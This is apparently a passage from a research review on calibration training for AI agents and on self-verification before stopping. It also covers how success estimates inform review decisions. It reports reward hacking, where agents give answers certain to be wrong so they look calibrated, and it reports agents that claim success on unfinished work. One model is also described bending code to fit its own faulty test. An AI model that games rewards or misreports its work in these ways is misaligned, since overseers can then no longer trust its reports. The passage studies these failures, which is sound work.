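These rewards don't help much if the model almost never states low confidence, a problem that Wang and colleagues found, as described in the previous section. They address it with supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample responses from the model and replace each stated confidence with the average of the model's accuracy on the question and the correctness of that response. The model then trains on both the answer and the confidence if the response is correct, but only on the confidence if it is wrong, so that it doesn't learn to repeat its errors.

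Yaldiz and colleagues read confidence from token probabilities and directly adjust the probability of the token that states the decision. This lowered ECE by up to 9 points while keeping the accuracy of outcome-only training.

### Search agents

Xuan and colleagues applied this kind of reward to tool-using agents. They trained three small models to answer factual questions by searching a local copy of Wikipedia, with rewards for the final answer and the stated confidence. The table shows results on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 questions that the agents had not trained on.

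| Model | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome only | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| | RLCR | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| | Margin-separated | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome only | 40.7% | 0.441 | 0.776 |
| | RLCR | 24.4% | 0.050 | 0.940 |
| | Margin-separated | 40.9% | 0.150 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3-4B | Outcome only | 42.2% | 0.287 | 0.874 |
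| | RLCR | 33.1% | 0.036 | 0.973 |
| | Margin-separated | 41.8% | 0.106 | 0.929 |

RLCR's calibration looks almost perfect here, but its accuracy fell by 9 to 16 points. Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking through "safe failure". An agent can predict its results very well by replacing doubtful answers with ones that are certain to be wrong, so an AUROC of 0.98 reached this way is not an improvement.

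Their alternative, the margin-separated reward, pays

1 + β₁ · (1 − (1 − q)²) for a right answer and −β₂ · q² for a wrong one.

The reward is at least 1 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence. This kept accuracy on SimpleQA-verified no more than half a point below that of outcome-only training, and AUROC rose for all three models.

The results of Xuan and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that strict separation is essential. When β₁ and β₂ both equal β, their reward simplifies to (1 + β) · correct − β · (q − correct)², which is RLCR with more weight on correctness. They also tested RLCR with the Brier term cut to a third. That version also separates right from wrong answers, since a right answer earns at least 2/3, and for β = ½ the two rewards differ only in scale. Their results were also close, with the reduced Brier version reaching 35.8%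 accuracy and an ECE of 0.203 on the 3B model. The safest conclusion is that correctness needs more weight than RLCR gives it. Unequal β₁ and β₂ would make the rewards differ by more than scale, but an honest estimate would then no longer earn the highest reward.

The trained agents remained very overconfident on the kinds of questions they had trained on, with ECEs of 0.24 to 0.33. The recalibration they beat was also weak: temperature scaling with the temperature fixed at 1.5, which lowered the 3B model's ECE on one set only from 0.528 to 0.500. A formula fitted to past outcomes would have removed far more of the error.

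The training carried over to a live web search service, where calibration was still better than with outcome-only training and accuracy stayed within a point. Xuan and colleagues trained a separate agent for mathematics with a Python interpreter, so that test shows how well the reward works on another task, not whether a learned skill transfers. ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on the 2024 AIME problems.

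### Scoring every step against the run's outcome

The methods so far produce one estimate when the work is finished. Hathidara, in the study whose metrics appeared earlier, trained an agent to estimate at every step whether its run will eventually succeed. At each turn, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chooses one action and then writes a number from 0 to 100 in a marked field. When the run ends, its outcome Y, 1 or 0, becomes the label for every step. The reward for a step with confidence c is

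r = w₁ · (1 − (c − Y)²) + w₂ · 4c(1 − c) + 0.2 · format

The first term is the Brier score turned into a reward. The second, the spread term, is largest at c = 0.5 and keeps the confidence away from 0 and 1. The last rewards a readable number. Within each GRPO group, a step's advantage is

(Y − group's average Y) + (r − group's average r)

so each step gets credit both for its run's success and for the quality of its estimate.

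Hathidara first trained the agent offline, on recordings of one run per task by the untrained agent. The agent learned to reproduce the recorded action and to state a confidence that fitted the recorded outcome. The pooled AUROC over all steps rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on ALFWorld's household tasks, from 0.58 to 0.72 on TextWorld's text adventures and from 0.46 to 0.85 on WebShop.

Much of this reflects how far the run had progressed. A predictor that used only the step number and output length scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. After Hathidara removed what those two features could explain, the trained agent's confidence still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained agent's scored near chance. So the training added predictive information beyond those features, although the WebShop test contained only about 20 successful steps.

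The choice of scoring rule seemed to have little effect on AUROC. Six versions of the calibration term, including one that used absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule, reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88 on WebShop, compared with 0.56 without the term. These results aren't evidence that the choice has no effect on calibration, because AUROC ignores the level of the estimates, which is what an improper rule distorts.

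Training also made the agent's token probabilities a less reliable predictor of success. Before training, the average uncertainty in these probabilities predicted success better than the agent's stated confidence in all three environments. Afterwards, it tended to rank failures above successes on TextWorld and WebShop (AUROC 0.40 and 0.43). Anyone who uses token probabilities to predict success, as HTC does, would have to refit the predictor after such training.

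### Live training on household tasks

In the live version, the agent made six attempts at each of four tasks per round, for 120 rounds. Hathidara compared agents trained with four variants of the calibration reward to the untrained agent and a control that learned only from task success and the format reward. "Balanced" variants give successes and failures equal total weight. "Dispersion" variants replace the spread term with a bonus for differing from the group's average confidence.

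| Training | Task success | ECE, all steps | ECE, first three steps | Average confidence, first three steps | AUROC, first three steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.1% | 0.419 | 0.277 | 48% | 0.689 |
| Format only | 18.8% | 0.429 | 0.290 | 48% | 0.708 |
| Brier, spread | 19.4% | 0.115 | 0.051 | 19% | 0.761 |
| Balanced, spread | 19.7% | 0.114 | 0.054 | 18% | 0.765 |
| Brier, dispersion | 18.9% | 0.054 | 0.116 | 11% | 0.790 |
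| Balanced, dispersion | 20.3% | 0.053 | 0.133 | 10% | 0.737 |

All four calibration rewards reduced expected calibration error (ECE) over all steps, and task success barely changed. The control's ECE didn't improve, so the calibration term caused the reduction.

Much of that gain came from learning that success was rare. Over all steps, the trained agents' Brier scores were 0.044 to 0.054, the same range they would get by always stating their base rate of success. In the first three steps, they scored 0.137 to 0.157, slightly better than the roughly 0.15 to 0.16 that a constant estimate would get.

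Ranking the versions by ECE over all steps is also misleading for anyone who wants an early warning. The two dispersion versions have the lowest error over all steps, but in the first three steps their estimates were 10% or 11% when about 20% of runs succeeded. The two spread versions were close to correct in those steps. Their higher error over all steps may come from the spread term, which raises the best estimate for a run that is certain to fail from 0% to 14%.

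Hathidara doesn't compare the training with Platt scaling, which would also have removed most of the untrained agent's calibration error without changing the model's weights. Training also improved the ranking, which recalibration couldn't have done. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. A live training run took about eight hours on one GPU, so the ranking gain takes little compute for an open model of this size.

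### Which tasks, not which attempts

On ALFWorld, the ranking improved because the agent better recognized hard tasks, rather than attempts that were going badly. Over the first three steps, the AUROC within tasks was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 afterwards, and no version improved significantly on the tasks that allowed a direct comparison. Hathidara had chosen this measure in advance as the test of success, and no version passed.

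The agent didn't become much better at ranking whole tasks either. If someone had attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, 36% of the runs would have succeeded before training and 35% to 36% after it. Training did make the ranking appear earlier. In one check, the untrained agent's most probable estimate at the first step was exactly 50% on all 64 tasks, and it began to distinguish between tasks only after seeing the result of an action. Training raised the AUROC at the first step from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

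The training signal favours this result. If an agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a task, all six attempts in a group fail about 74% of the time. Their outcomes then give no contrast between attempts, but the calibration term still rewards an attempt that stated 20% more than one that stated 60%, so training lowers the confidence for the whole task from the first step. The agent can learn to tell attempts apart only from groups with both outcomes, and early in an attempt there may be little to learn. Probes on the activations of stronger coding agents also found almost no information about a particular attempt in its first turns.

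TextWorld is a partial exception. Task success there rose from 14.6% to 26.2%, and the AUROC within tasks improved by 0.27 at the first step and 0.07 over the first three. Both gains were statistically significant, but there was no gain over the full run. The average over the first three steps rose only from 0.48 to 0.51, which is about chance, and the format-only control reached 0.52. Hathidara doesn't attribute the gain to the calibration term, because the agent also changed how often it stated a readable number. A live run on WebShop was inconclusive because the agent succeeded in fewer than 2% of its attempts.

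### How the training goes wrong

Training can fail completely when it rewards calibration alone. When Damani and colleagues trained an already capable model on the Brier score without the correctness term, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its calibration was perfect because its accuracy had fallen to 0%. Applying the reward only to the analysis and confidence tokens prevented this and kept accuracy at 62.0%, but the AUROC was just 0.53. Plotting task success beside calibration throughout such training would reveal this kind of collapse.

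Recorded confidence can also become constant because the agent stops stating it. Hathidara counts a missing number as 50%. When he used PPO, whose second network starts out unable to predict rewards, noisy early updates led the agent to stop writing readable numbers. Every attempt in a group then got the same calibration reward, so the agent had no incentive to start writing them again. The AUROC was exactly 0.50 in all three runs. Missing numbers can also make a method look better than it is, because an agent that merely starts filling in the field will seem to have become better at judging its own success. Using a format-only control and reporting how often the number is present both guard against this. Ma and colleagues subtract a full point for a malformed reply, and violations fell from 1.6% to about 0.2% within 40 rounds.

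The spread term is meant to prevent collapse, but in offline tests on WebShop it lowered AUROC from 0.75 without the term to 0.56 at the largest weight tested, as more estimates clustered in the middle of the scale.

Accuracy can fall for reasons unrelated to incentives. Damani and colleagues gave one model 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis before training it on maths with RLCR. It had the best calibration of their maths models, but its accuracy on other subjects was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. It often found the right answer but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field, a habit from the maths training. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%. Reading a sample of failed outputs would reveal a fault like this much faster than checking the metrics.

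### Larger models

The largest models in these experiments have 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest agents of autumn 2026. At that size, DCPO still improved calibration over outcome-only training without reducing accuracy. Averaged over the five maths sets, Qwen3-14B got 64.5% right with an ECE of 0.135 after DCPO, 59.8% with 0.140 after RLCR, and 64.3% with 0.217 after outcome-only training.

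Evidence from agents with 14 billion parameters is more limited. Hathidara repeated the live ALFWorld training with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the pooled AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729, a difference that could be due to chance. Only six or seven test tasks had both successes and failures, too few to measure ranking within tasks. A larger model starts with a higher success rate, and when most attempts succeed, the groups of attempts with identical outcomes are mostly successes. The same reward would then raise confidence on those tasks. Testing whether training also teaches the agent to recognize its rarer failures would require tasks where it sometimes fails.

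## Training coding and computer-use agents to check their work before stopping

An agent usually ends its own run by writing a final message or calling an action such as "done". If it wrongly judges the task complete, it stops early and the unfinished work becomes the result. Calibration rewards change the confidence an agent states when it stops. Training can also teach the agent to run tests or inspect the screen before it stops, a practice researchers call self-verification.

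Lack of time explains few failures. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng and colleagues found that 12% of failed steps ended within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed step left 77 to 93 minutes unused. When the same model passed a step in some runs and failed it in others, the passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long, so the agents don't seem to fail because they stop sooner than usual.

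### How often agents stop with the work unfinished

In 52% of the failed steps, Zeng and colleagues' agents reported the step as complete and named no shortcoming. In another 26%, the agents named failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.

*DeployBench* (2026) tests whether agents can get published research software running. Agents chose to stop in 102 of 181 failed runs. They reported success in 60 of those 102 runs and partial success in 32. The reports of partial success were informative, because only 1 of the 33 runs that ended with one passed the benchmark's check.

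Computer-use agents do no better. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on Qwen3.7-plus on 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. The agent could declare failure but never did in about 9,100 calls. In one run it wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then called "done". *DevicesWorld* (2026) found the same kind of ending in tasks that span several devices, and Advani found it in everyday app tasks.

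| Study | Agents and tasks | Failures that ended in a claim of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeng and colleagues | Nine coding agents, steps of long projects | 52% |
| *DeployBench* | Five agents, research software | 33% |
| Advani | Agents with explicit completion signals, everyday apps | 76% |
| *DevicesWorld* | Several agents, multiple devices | 58% (GPT-5.5: 75%) |
| Kumar and colleagues | Qwen3.7-plus, desktop tasks | 90% |

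These rates don't show how far to trust a claim of success. An agent that always claims success scores 100% here even if it fails only once in a thousand runs. Judging a claim requires comparing how often such claims are true with how often all runs succeed. For the Qwen3.7-plus agent, 80.7% of the claims were true and 80.3% of all runs succeeded, so its claims carried almost no information. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a weaker open agent, the figures were 44.9% and 32.1%.

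Agents sometimes stop when only one click remains. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of desktop agents for blind users, an agent had to save a Word file as a PDF. It found the export option and selected PDF, but never clicked Save.

Stopping too early or checking poorly may account for a larger share of failures in stronger agents. *CLI-Universe* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to identify the main cause of each failed run on Terminal-Bench 2. These problems accounted for most of the strongest models' failures. For a 32-billion-parameter model, they accounted for 27% of failures, and trouble carrying out the task accounted for 44%.

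*CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) found that giving small agents more steps reduced the number of runs that ended at the step limit but produced more false completions. It also tested a verification prompt that rejected a premature "done" and explained why. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B repeated "done" after 73.4% of these rejections.

### What a passing test is worth

Suppose an agent solves 40% of its tasks. Its own tests pass 95% of its correct solutions and 50% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, 38 of the 40 correct ones pass and so do 30 of the 60 wrong ones. By Bayes' rule,

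P(correct | pass) = (0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.50) = 0.38 / 0.68 ≈ 0.56

A pass therefore raises the chance of success only from 40% to 56%. A failure is much more informative, since only 2 of the 32 solutions that fail the tests (about 6%) are correct. An agent that reports 95% confidence whenever a solution passes is overconfident by 39 percentage points on those solutions.

The pass rate for wrong solutions matters most here. If the tests passed every correct solution, the chance that a passing solution is correct would rise only from 56% to 57%. If they instead passed only 25% of wrong solutions, it would rise to 72%. More tests help only if they catch different errors. If the 30 wrong solutions that pass all rest on a misreading of the task that the tests share, a thousand more tests based on that misreading would leave the chance at 56%.

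The tests agents run on their own work can be even weaker checks. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, build 73 software features in successive stages. The agents never saw the hidden tests. In 73.8% of the stages, the last test the agent ran had passed.

| Agent's own last test | Share of stages that passed the hidden tests of new behaviour |
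| --- | --- |
| Passed | 52.7% |
| Failed | 45.2% |
| All stages | 50.4% |

These figures imply that about 77% of the correct stages ended with a passing self-test, but so did about 70% of the wrong ones. A pass multiplied the odds of success by only 1.1, compared with 1.9 in the worked example. When Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, success rates were 52.9% after a passing self-test and 47.9% after a failing one, so differences in difficulty don't explain why self-tests predicted success so weakly. Over all stages, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 68.6% of the time after a passing self-test and 68.1% after a failing one.

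The failing results were uninformative partly because agents tended to stop with a test still failing only when they considered the failure irrelevant. Of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, agents called the failure unrelated or pre-existing in 321, but they had checked this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321. Still, nearly half of the 367 stages were correct, so many of the dismissals were probably right.

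Wu and colleagues describe an older test of single bug fixes, in which passing model-written tests was stronger evidence of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 229 patches that passed such tests, and 50 of them failed the hidden evaluation. GPT-4o produced 176, of which 58 failed. A patch that passed therefore had a 78% chance of success for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 67% for GPT-4o, though how much a pass raised that chance depends on what share of all patches worked.

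### Why agents' checks miss their own errors

An agent that misreads a requirement can write the same mistake into its code and its tests. Wang and colleagues looked at stages where the agent's tests covered every acceptance criterion and passed, but the hidden tests failed. They excluded stages that followed a failed one, to rule out inherited bugs. In a sample of 60, the specifications explicitly stated the first expectation the code failed to meet in 34 cases and implied it in 12. In the other 14, it followed from the starting repository, so the agents had the information they needed in all 60 cases but tested for the wrong behaviour.

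A wrong test can also lead an agent to damage the code. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) warns that incorrect expectations in a test can misdirect a repair. In one of Zeng and colleagues' runs, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the arguments of an email command to match a test it had written, although the official standard in its workspace gave the opposite order.

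Other checks confirm an answer without trying to refute it. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was asked to find the smallest multiple of 30 containing only the digits 0 and 2. It answered 222 and "verified" this by showing that 222 is divisible by 2 and by 3. Every multiple of 6 passes that check, but a multiple of 30 must also end in 0. Checking the last digit would have exposed the error and led to 2220.

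*DeployBench* found similar errors in more realistic work. GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran a meaningful check in all 32 failures where they chose to stop. The checks tested the wrong thing, were less strict than the benchmark or missed requirements specific to the task.

Running a project's existing tests avoids the agent's misreading, but those tests may never run the new code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,350 Python changes by coding agents and found that existing tests ran only 27.0% of the changed lines, compared with 61.5% in Java.

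Agents can write tests that catch many ordinary bugs. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), Claude's tests detected 75% of small planted faults, Cursor's 65%, Codex's 55% and human-written tests 57%. The agents' tests therefore missed 25% to 45%, not far from the 50% in the worked example. They would probably miss more of an agent's own errors, because these, unlike planted faults, can come from a misreading of the task that the tests share.

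Checking against an independent reference helps more than running additional tests of the same kind. In Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, a successful Claude Opus 5.5 run on a task about encrypted connections built an established conformance suite and fixed the bugs it exposed. In another task, an agent compared its upgraded web application with the original, noticed that two requests behaved differently, and reversed the upgrade that had caused the difference. A GPT-6 Astra run made the same upgrade without that comparison and failed.

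*ExecCritic* (2026) uses a separate agent to write the tests. That agent must cite evidence for what it expects and list the interpretations it rejected. It must also run the tests on the unfixed code, because a test that already passes there can't show that the fix worked. If the agent that writes the fix uses the same model, both agents may still misread the request in the same way.

### Rewarding a model for judging its own solutions

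The method in *Trust, But Verify*, called RISE, trains one model to solve problems and judge its solutions. In each round:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each maths problem.
2. A checker gives each solution 1 point if it is right, −0.5 if it is wrong and −1 if the answer isn't in the required format.
3. The model receives some of these solutions back and predicts their scores.
4. Its judgment earns a reward if the predicted score matches the checker's.
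5. Training updates the model on the solutions and the judgments together.

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on 8,523 problems and tested them on five sets of maths problems. The control used the same training without the judging task. The last column gives a baseline calculated from the solving accuracies. It is the score a model would get by giving every solution in a set the same verdict, whichever is right more often for that set.

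| Model | Problems solved, control → RISE | Judgments correct, control → RISE | Best constant verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 24.0% → 24.4% | 26.8% → 74.5% | about 77% |
| 3B | 32.5% → 33.5% | 35.8% → 74.3% | about 72% |
| 7B | 41.7% → 42.9% | 46.6% → 69.2% | about 69% |

The large gains in judging are therefore less impressive than they look. On average, only the 3B model did better than a baseline that always gives the same verdict. Much of what the models learned was that their solutions to hard problems are usually wrong.

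That is still a useful lesson for a model that approves almost everything. Based on the figures for the AIME competition, the 7B control rejected at most 25% of its wrong solutions, while the RISE model rejected at least 71%. There is also some evidence of finer judgment: when the model solved each problem four times, weighting the vote by its own judgments raised accuracy over a plain majority vote by 1.9 points for the 7B model, but only 0.2 points for the 3B model.

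During training, the model needs to judge solutions generated by its current version. When Liu and colleagues instead used solutions collected in advance from the finished control model, the trained model solved problems about as well but was much worse at judging its own solutions.

### Training coding agents to write tests

*ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to test the programs it writes, whereas in RISE the model gives a verdict on its own answer. ReVeal's model writes a program and then test cases with expected outputs. A tool runs the program on those cases, and the model revises both the program and the tests. It stops when the program passes or when it reaches the turn limit.

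The training used 11,151 competitive programming problems with known solutions and allowed at most three rounds of writing and testing. The reward has three parts:

- The final program earns up to 5 points for the share of official tests it passes, plus or minus 1 for format.
- Each revision earns a reward for how much it improves on the previous program.
- Each set of tests earns the share of its cases that the known correct solution passes.

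Code-writing turns get no credit for the accuracy of the tests that follow, because the model could otherwise increase its reward by writing trivial programs that are easy to test.

During training, the share of valid tests rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the model solved 36.9% with its first program, 39.5% by the third round and 42.4% by the nineteenth. Ordinary training on single attempts gave 36.5%, so nearly all the gain over it came from revising.

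The reward is for tests that correct programs pass, not for tests that wrong programs fail, so an easy test earns as much as a demanding one. In the worked example, this would push the share of correct programs that pass from 95% towards 100%, which barely matters, and do nothing directly about the 50% of wrong programs that pass. The tests clearly caught some errors, since the programs improved, but rewarding tests that known wrong programs fail would address the weakness more directly.

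*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) adds a reward for verification when training agents to repair real repositories. An agent trained by reinforcement learning for correctness alone solved 39.6% of 270 new issues from SWE-bench Verified. Adding the verification reward, from the same starting model, raised this to 43.0%, about nine more issues, and raised the study's measure of verification precision from 28.5% to 41.7%. When the same amount of credit was given out in shuffled order, the agent solved only 40.0% of issues and its verification precision was only 31.5%, which suggests that the gains depend on which parts of the agent's checking are rewarded.

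### Learned verifiers for finished runs

A model can also learn to predict success by reading a run, without executing anything. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a model with 30 billion parameters on runs that unit tests had labelled. It reads the whole run and answers YES or NO, and its score is

P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

Picking the attempt that the verifier scored highest out of 32 raised success on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for Qwen3-Coder-Max. The verifier only chose between attempts at the same task, so recognising easy tasks couldn't have produced these gains. Agentless, an older method that chooses by generated tests, reached 52.6% and 65.0% respectively, which is another sign that such tests are weak evidence.

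The scores were also well calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.05, but this required a lot of training data. A verifier trained on 500 examples had an ECE of 0.481, seven times that of one trained on 100,000.

Calibration may matter when the verifier's score serves as a reward. Shum and colleagues compared two early verifiers that were almost equally good at picking the best attempt. Training was stable with one but collapsed with the other, which had about three times the calibration error. That verifier was also worse at ranking runs, so the comparison doesn't show which weakness caused the collapse. Adding the final verifier's score to a reward based on tests raised the trained agent's success rate from 51.8% to 54.8%.

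*SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a similar verifier to reason before giving its verdict, with a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. On one set of 5,846 runs, this raised accuracy from 52% to 62%. Approving every run would have been 68% accurate, since that share of the runs had succeeded. The training did make the verifier better at telling successful runs from failed ones, as Youden's J rose from 0.10 to 0.19.

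### Training screen agents to show that the goal holds

A computer-use agent often can't run a test, but it can look for evidence that it succeeded. *SmartSnap* (2025) trains phone agents to complete a task and then submit such evidence. If an agent installs a browser extension, the confirmation box closing doesn't show that the installation worked, so the agent should also look for the extension's icon in the toolbar.

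Each piece of evidence is an action paired with what the phone returned. The agent submits only the numbers of the steps it wants to cite, so it can't rewrite what happened. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, judges the evidence three times and must not assume anything that the evidence doesn't show. The agent receives a reward of 0.2 for relevant evidence and another 0.8 if DeepSeek-R1 judges the task complete at least two of the three times. It also loses a point for a malformed reply and a small amount for each piece of evidence.

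The researchers trained on 726 tasks and tested on 138 from AndroidLab, a phone benchmark. The agents read text descriptions of the screen, not images.

| Model | Success before training | Standard demonstrations | Demonstrations with evidence | Reinforcement learning added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 20.3% | 23.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.3% | 20.3% | 30.2% | 30.4% |
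| Qwen3-8B | 10.1% | 19.6% | 26.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.1% | 22.5% | 29.0% | 34.8% |

The agents improved substantially, but the comparison doesn't establish that seeking evidence was the cause, because the demonstrations with evidence also came from stronger models and no version was trained with reinforcement learning for success alone. The main results don't include false completion rates, so they don't show whether the trained agents became better at knowing when to stop.

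The reward also creates the incentive to guess described earlier. Evidence that Wi-Fi is still on earns 0.2 whether the agent admits that it failed to turn it off or wrongly claims success, so claiming success never lowers the reward and sometimes raises it by 0.8.

Some systems add a check without training the agent. *VLAA-GUI* (2026) lists completion criteria that are visible on screen and uses a separate verifier to guard against premature stopping, which lowered false completion rates. Lee and Choi sample four more actions whenever an agent proposes "done", and let it stop only if all of them agree. With a 50-step limit, the success rate of OpenCUA-7B, a small screen agent, rose from 27.2% to 31.1%. They left this check off for Qwen3-VL-8B, whose samples were unanimous 88.2% of the time.

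### When checking costs more than it saves

Whether tests are worth running can depend on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of its tasks and has the tests from the worked example. Out of 100 solutions, about 5 correct ones and 2 or 3 wrong ones fail the tests. About two thirds of the failures are therefore false alarms, and acting on them may break working code.

More checking also brings diminishing returns. *ReVeal* gained 2.6 points from the second and third rounds, but only 2.9 from the next sixteen. In the study of planted faults, Claude's detection rate was about 20 percentage points higher than Codex's, but Claude used ten times as many output tokens and took 38 minutes instead of 3.

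An agent that is slow to recognise success can also undo it. In *Are We There Yet?*, one agent added a sheet to an Excel file as requested but then kept adding more.

### Better estimates or only more successes?

Checking can raise an agent's success rate without improving its judgment of whether it succeeded. Suppose the agent in the worked example starts again whenever its tests fail, and each new attempt has the same 40% chance of success. It needs about 1.5 attempts per task, and 56% of its submissions are correct instead of 40%. If it states 90% confidence every time, its overconfidence falls from 50 percentage points to 34 only because more of its submissions are correct.

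Repairing until the tests pass also means that every submission has passed, so a pass no longer helps distinguish correct submissions from incorrect ones. If the agent instead submitted its first attempt and stated a 56% chance of success after a pass and 6% after a failure, only 40% of its submissions would be correct, but its estimates would be calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.725. Repairing until the tests pass may be one reason why the final self-tests in *FeatureArc* were so uninformative.

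The training studies mostly measure how often agents succeed. *ReVeal* and *SmartSnap* report better results but not better success estimates, and Shum and colleagues measured the calibration of a separate verifier. RISE comes closest to measuring the model's judgment of its own work, and that judgment improved mostly by becoming stricter. *ReVeal*, *SmartSnap* and RISE all trained models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the gains may differ for the strongest agents of autumn 2026.

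Wu and colleagues point out that a test stops being unseen validation once the agent has used it to revise a patch. To get both a better patch and a usable estimate of whether it is correct, an agent could repair its code with one set of tests and run a second set only once, just before stopping. A formula fitted to past outcomes could then estimate the chance of success from the result of that last check, whether the first version passed, and how many repairs followed. The second set should come from a different source, such as a reference implementation or a conformance suite, so that it doesn't repeat any misreading of the task in the first set.

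## Deciding what to do with a success estimate

A success estimate can be used to decide whether to accept an agent's work, review it, try again, stop a run early or decline to start. The right choice also depends on how much harm an error would do and how much time or money a check would take.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose a correct code change is worth 1, a wrong one that someone accepts costs 4, and a review costs 0.5 and catches every error. If the chance of success is p, the average value of each action is

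- accept without review: p − 4(1 − p)
- review: p − 0.5
- discard: 0

Accepting is better than reviewing only if 4(1 − p) is less than 0.5, so p must be above 0.875. Reviewing is better than discarding if p is above 0.5.

Suppose an agent states 0.9 when the true chance is 0.4. Accepting its work should earn 0.5 per task according to the estimate, but it actually loses 2.0 on average. Reviewing everything loses only 0.1 per task, and discarding everything loses nothing. Real gaps can be larger. In the standard reviews by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77%, but only 22% of the patches worked. With these payoffs, reviewing is the best choice at an estimate of 77% and should earn 0.27 per patch, but it would actually lose 0.28.

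Calibration alone prevents such losses, but a net gain may also require discrimination. Agents B and C from the earlier table are both calibrated. Agent B states 30% for every run, so the best policy is to discard all its work. Agent C states 60% for 40 of its 100 runs, and reviewing only those yields an average net gain of 0.1 per reviewed run.

Skipping review is worthwhile when the estimated probability of success is above 1 minus the cost of a review divided by the cost of an accepted error. If an error costs 50 instead of 4, this threshold rises to 99%. If review catches only half of the errors, it is never the best choice at the original costs, because discarding the work is better when the estimate is below 80% and accepting it is better when the estimate is above 80%. Claude Opus 5.5, the most discerning reviewer in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, missed 77% of the wrong code.

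### Accepting the runs an agent is surest of

A risk-coverage curve shows how reliable the accepted work is when people accept only runs with estimates above a cutoff. It plots the error rate among accepted runs (risk) against the share of all runs accepted (coverage) as the cutoff is lowered. If the estimates are informative, risk starts low and rises to the overall error rate as coverage reaches 100%.

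*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) gives an example from a model that produces single answers. The model got 7.3% of 1,218 answers wrong, compared with 2.6% of the most confident 80% and none of the most confident 35%. The least confident fifth contained 64 of the 89 errors.

The threshold should apply to each group of answers, not to the average of everything accepted. With the prices above, the threshold is 87.5%. The least confident fifth of these answers should go to review because only 74% of them are right, even though 92.7% of all the answers are. Errors and reviews then cost 0.18 per answer, compared with 0.29 for accepting everything and 0.50 for reviewing everything.

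The curve depends only on the order of the estimates, so a poorly calibrated agent can still have a good curve. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), the estimates for an agent's individual decisions had an ECE of 0.129, but the area under the curve was 0.019, compared with 0.145 for escalating decisions at random. Choosing a cutoff on the agent's scale still requires labelled runs.

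Agents that succeed about equally often can need different amounts of review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. For each system, they looked for a rule that met a reliability target while escalating as few verdicts as possible to a clinician, then tested that rule on new cases. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To meet a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed human review in 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 29.6%.

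If clinicians corrected every error they saw, reviewing roughly an eighth of cases at random would bring either agent to 76% on average. The much higher figures may be partly due to the safety margin needed to show, on a limited number of new cases, that the system meets its target.

### Choosing which tasks to start

An estimate made before a run can be used to decide whether to start it, as in Barkan and colleagues' coding contracts. If the budget can't cover every task, estimates can also be used to decide which to run first.

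Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the value of such choices by replaying recorded runs under fixed token budgets. At each turn, a policy picks a task and draws one of the agent's past runs of it at random. The run's tokens come off the budget, and a solved task drops out. The simplest policy takes the tasks in turn. Another starts with the tasks that have the highest

score = another model's success rate on the task / this agent's average token cost on the task

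With 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 53 tasks with turn-taking, 167 with this ranking, and 173 with a policy given the agent's own success rates. Across the settings tested, the ranking solved up to 3.5 times as many tasks as turn-taking.

The ranking worked well because the two models tended to do poorly on the same tasks (their success rates had a correlation of 0.86). Information from a less similar model can reduce the number of tasks solved. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, a policy that learned from results as it went solved 52.5 tasks when it started with no information, but 46.1 when it started with results from Llama-3 models.

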